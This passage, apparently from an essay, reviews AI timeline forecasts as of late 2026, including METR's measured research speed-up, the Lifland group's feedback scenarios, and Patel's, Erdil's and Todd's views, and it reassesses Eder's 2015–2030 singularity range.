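1. AI progress comes from more training computing and from better methods. If each used to supply half and computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
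2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not increase, tripling the output requires nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, Cotra suggests that researchers now need a speed-up of about ten.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. Cotra's second step assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If it could not replace them at all, no amount of AI labour would have doubled the pace. METR's finding, if it is right, therefore counts against the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, so the finding does not show that people have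 become unnecessary.

### The November forecast with less feedback

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about what results from attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to it. The conversion mixes two periods. The 80% refers to the present, but the 1.9 is an average over a year, and METR thinks other factors influenced the first months of that year.

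Every forecaster in the update now expects that in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The update shows how much feedback contributes to the first date. In one calculation, the group kept only the runs of its model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. AI's help continues to grow in those runs. In another, AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent rate. The last row of the table also removes AI's present help, by multiplying the remaining eight to ten months by 1.7.

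| AI's help with AI research | AI can replace the best human researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps growing | February 2027 |
| Stays at its present level | July to September 2027 |
| Stops | About January to April 2028 |

Removing the feedback therefore delays the milestone by roughly a year. That gap overstates the feedback's effect, because most of the runs behind the February date also start with more skilled AI than the simple extrapolation does. In these forecasts, AI is so close to the milestone that it would get there soon even if progress didn't speed up. Feedback matters much more after the milestone, when the group expects AI researchers to improve their successors.

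The dates depend more on whether METR's number is right. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues reasonably concluded that something in the model was wrong. But such a surprising result is more likely than usual to be a measurement error, especially when most of the supporting evidence is secret. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, and there would be much less reason to revise the August forecast. The group's other extrapolations, which use Anthropic's data on automation and employees' reports of uplift, give dates of late 2027 and mid-2028.

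### Patel, Sentinel and Erdil

AI's progress in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel also cites METR, but the essay's argument is about what kind of work AI research is. In three years, models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that they still show little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories want a method that works and care little about theory. The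 transformer, the design behind today's language models, combined existing ideas, and an AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented it two years earlier.

This is a good argument for expecting many useful small inventions. Its weakness is that a training method is much harder to check than a proof. In Epoch AI's test of this kind of invention, models achieved little of the improvement that the human method produced.

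AI also doesn't need to be able to do every office job to automate AI research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work and sees no such dramatic change. Patel agrees that models' weakness at learning on the job limits their usefulness, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

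The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November. In January 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus still put "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in 2033, according to FAI.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, forecasts later dates. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

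Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own progress, not that current AI is good. An intelligence explosion on this timescale requires better AI to keep getting more progress from roughly the same chips and real-world data, through many tenfold improvements, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that. METR's report does not settle the question, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still run out of easy ideas. Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

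Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than Erdil's median of 2040 suggests. Their probabilities for the next two years differ by a factor of about 2.5, and both think the danger is already serious enough to need a plan.

The forecasts also date different events, so their spread is not a simple measure of disagreement.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eder, 2003 | A singularity, seven years after computing undercuts design engineers | 2015 to 2030 |
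| Kurzweil, 2005 | New computing each year exceeds all human brains a billionfold | About 2045 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Somebody can afford to train transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Sentinel, 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel, 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

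Lifland's and Erdil's forecasts are consistent with each other if AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

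Like most of the others, Todd was too cautious. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused the article of repeating company hype. Yet its figures for what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. Todd also expected four sources of progress to keep working through 2028, and all have so far: pretraining (the first, general stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computing while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

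This 18-month record is a good reason not to trust a forecast just because it sounds cautious. It is weaker evidence for any particular date, because it is short and the pace could change. Over longer periods, people have also predicted the singularity too early. Yudkowsky's favoured range of 2008 to 2015 passed without one.

### Eder's range in December 2026

Eder was right about the price of computing, which fell to $30,000 per teraflop by 2006 and to $30 between 2017 and about 2023, at the precision neural networks use.

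Eder was wrong about what those prices would bring. Twenty years after the first threshold, economic crossover has happened for choosing some experiments and perhaps for designing small standard processors, but not for general design work. Most of the delay came from missing software, which Eder's formula doesn't include.

The seven-year lag has therefore not had a fair test. It ended in 2013 if counted from one price threshold, and ends between 2024 and 2030 if counted from the other, but for most of that time there was no general design machine to deploy. Evidence from offices and software firms suggests a lag of several years, and generative AI has been on the market for only four.

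The singularity has not happened. Of all fields, mathematics comes closest to changing faster than people can follow. Almost 12 of the 16 years in Eder's range have passed, leaving 2027 to 2030.

Several forecasters now expect the most important developments in those last four years, which makes Eder's range look better than it did a decade ago. But if general crossover came in 2027, his own method, which adds seven years, would put the singularity in 2034, outside that range. For the singularity to fall within the range, the lag would have to shrink to about three years, as LaTorra suggested it might.
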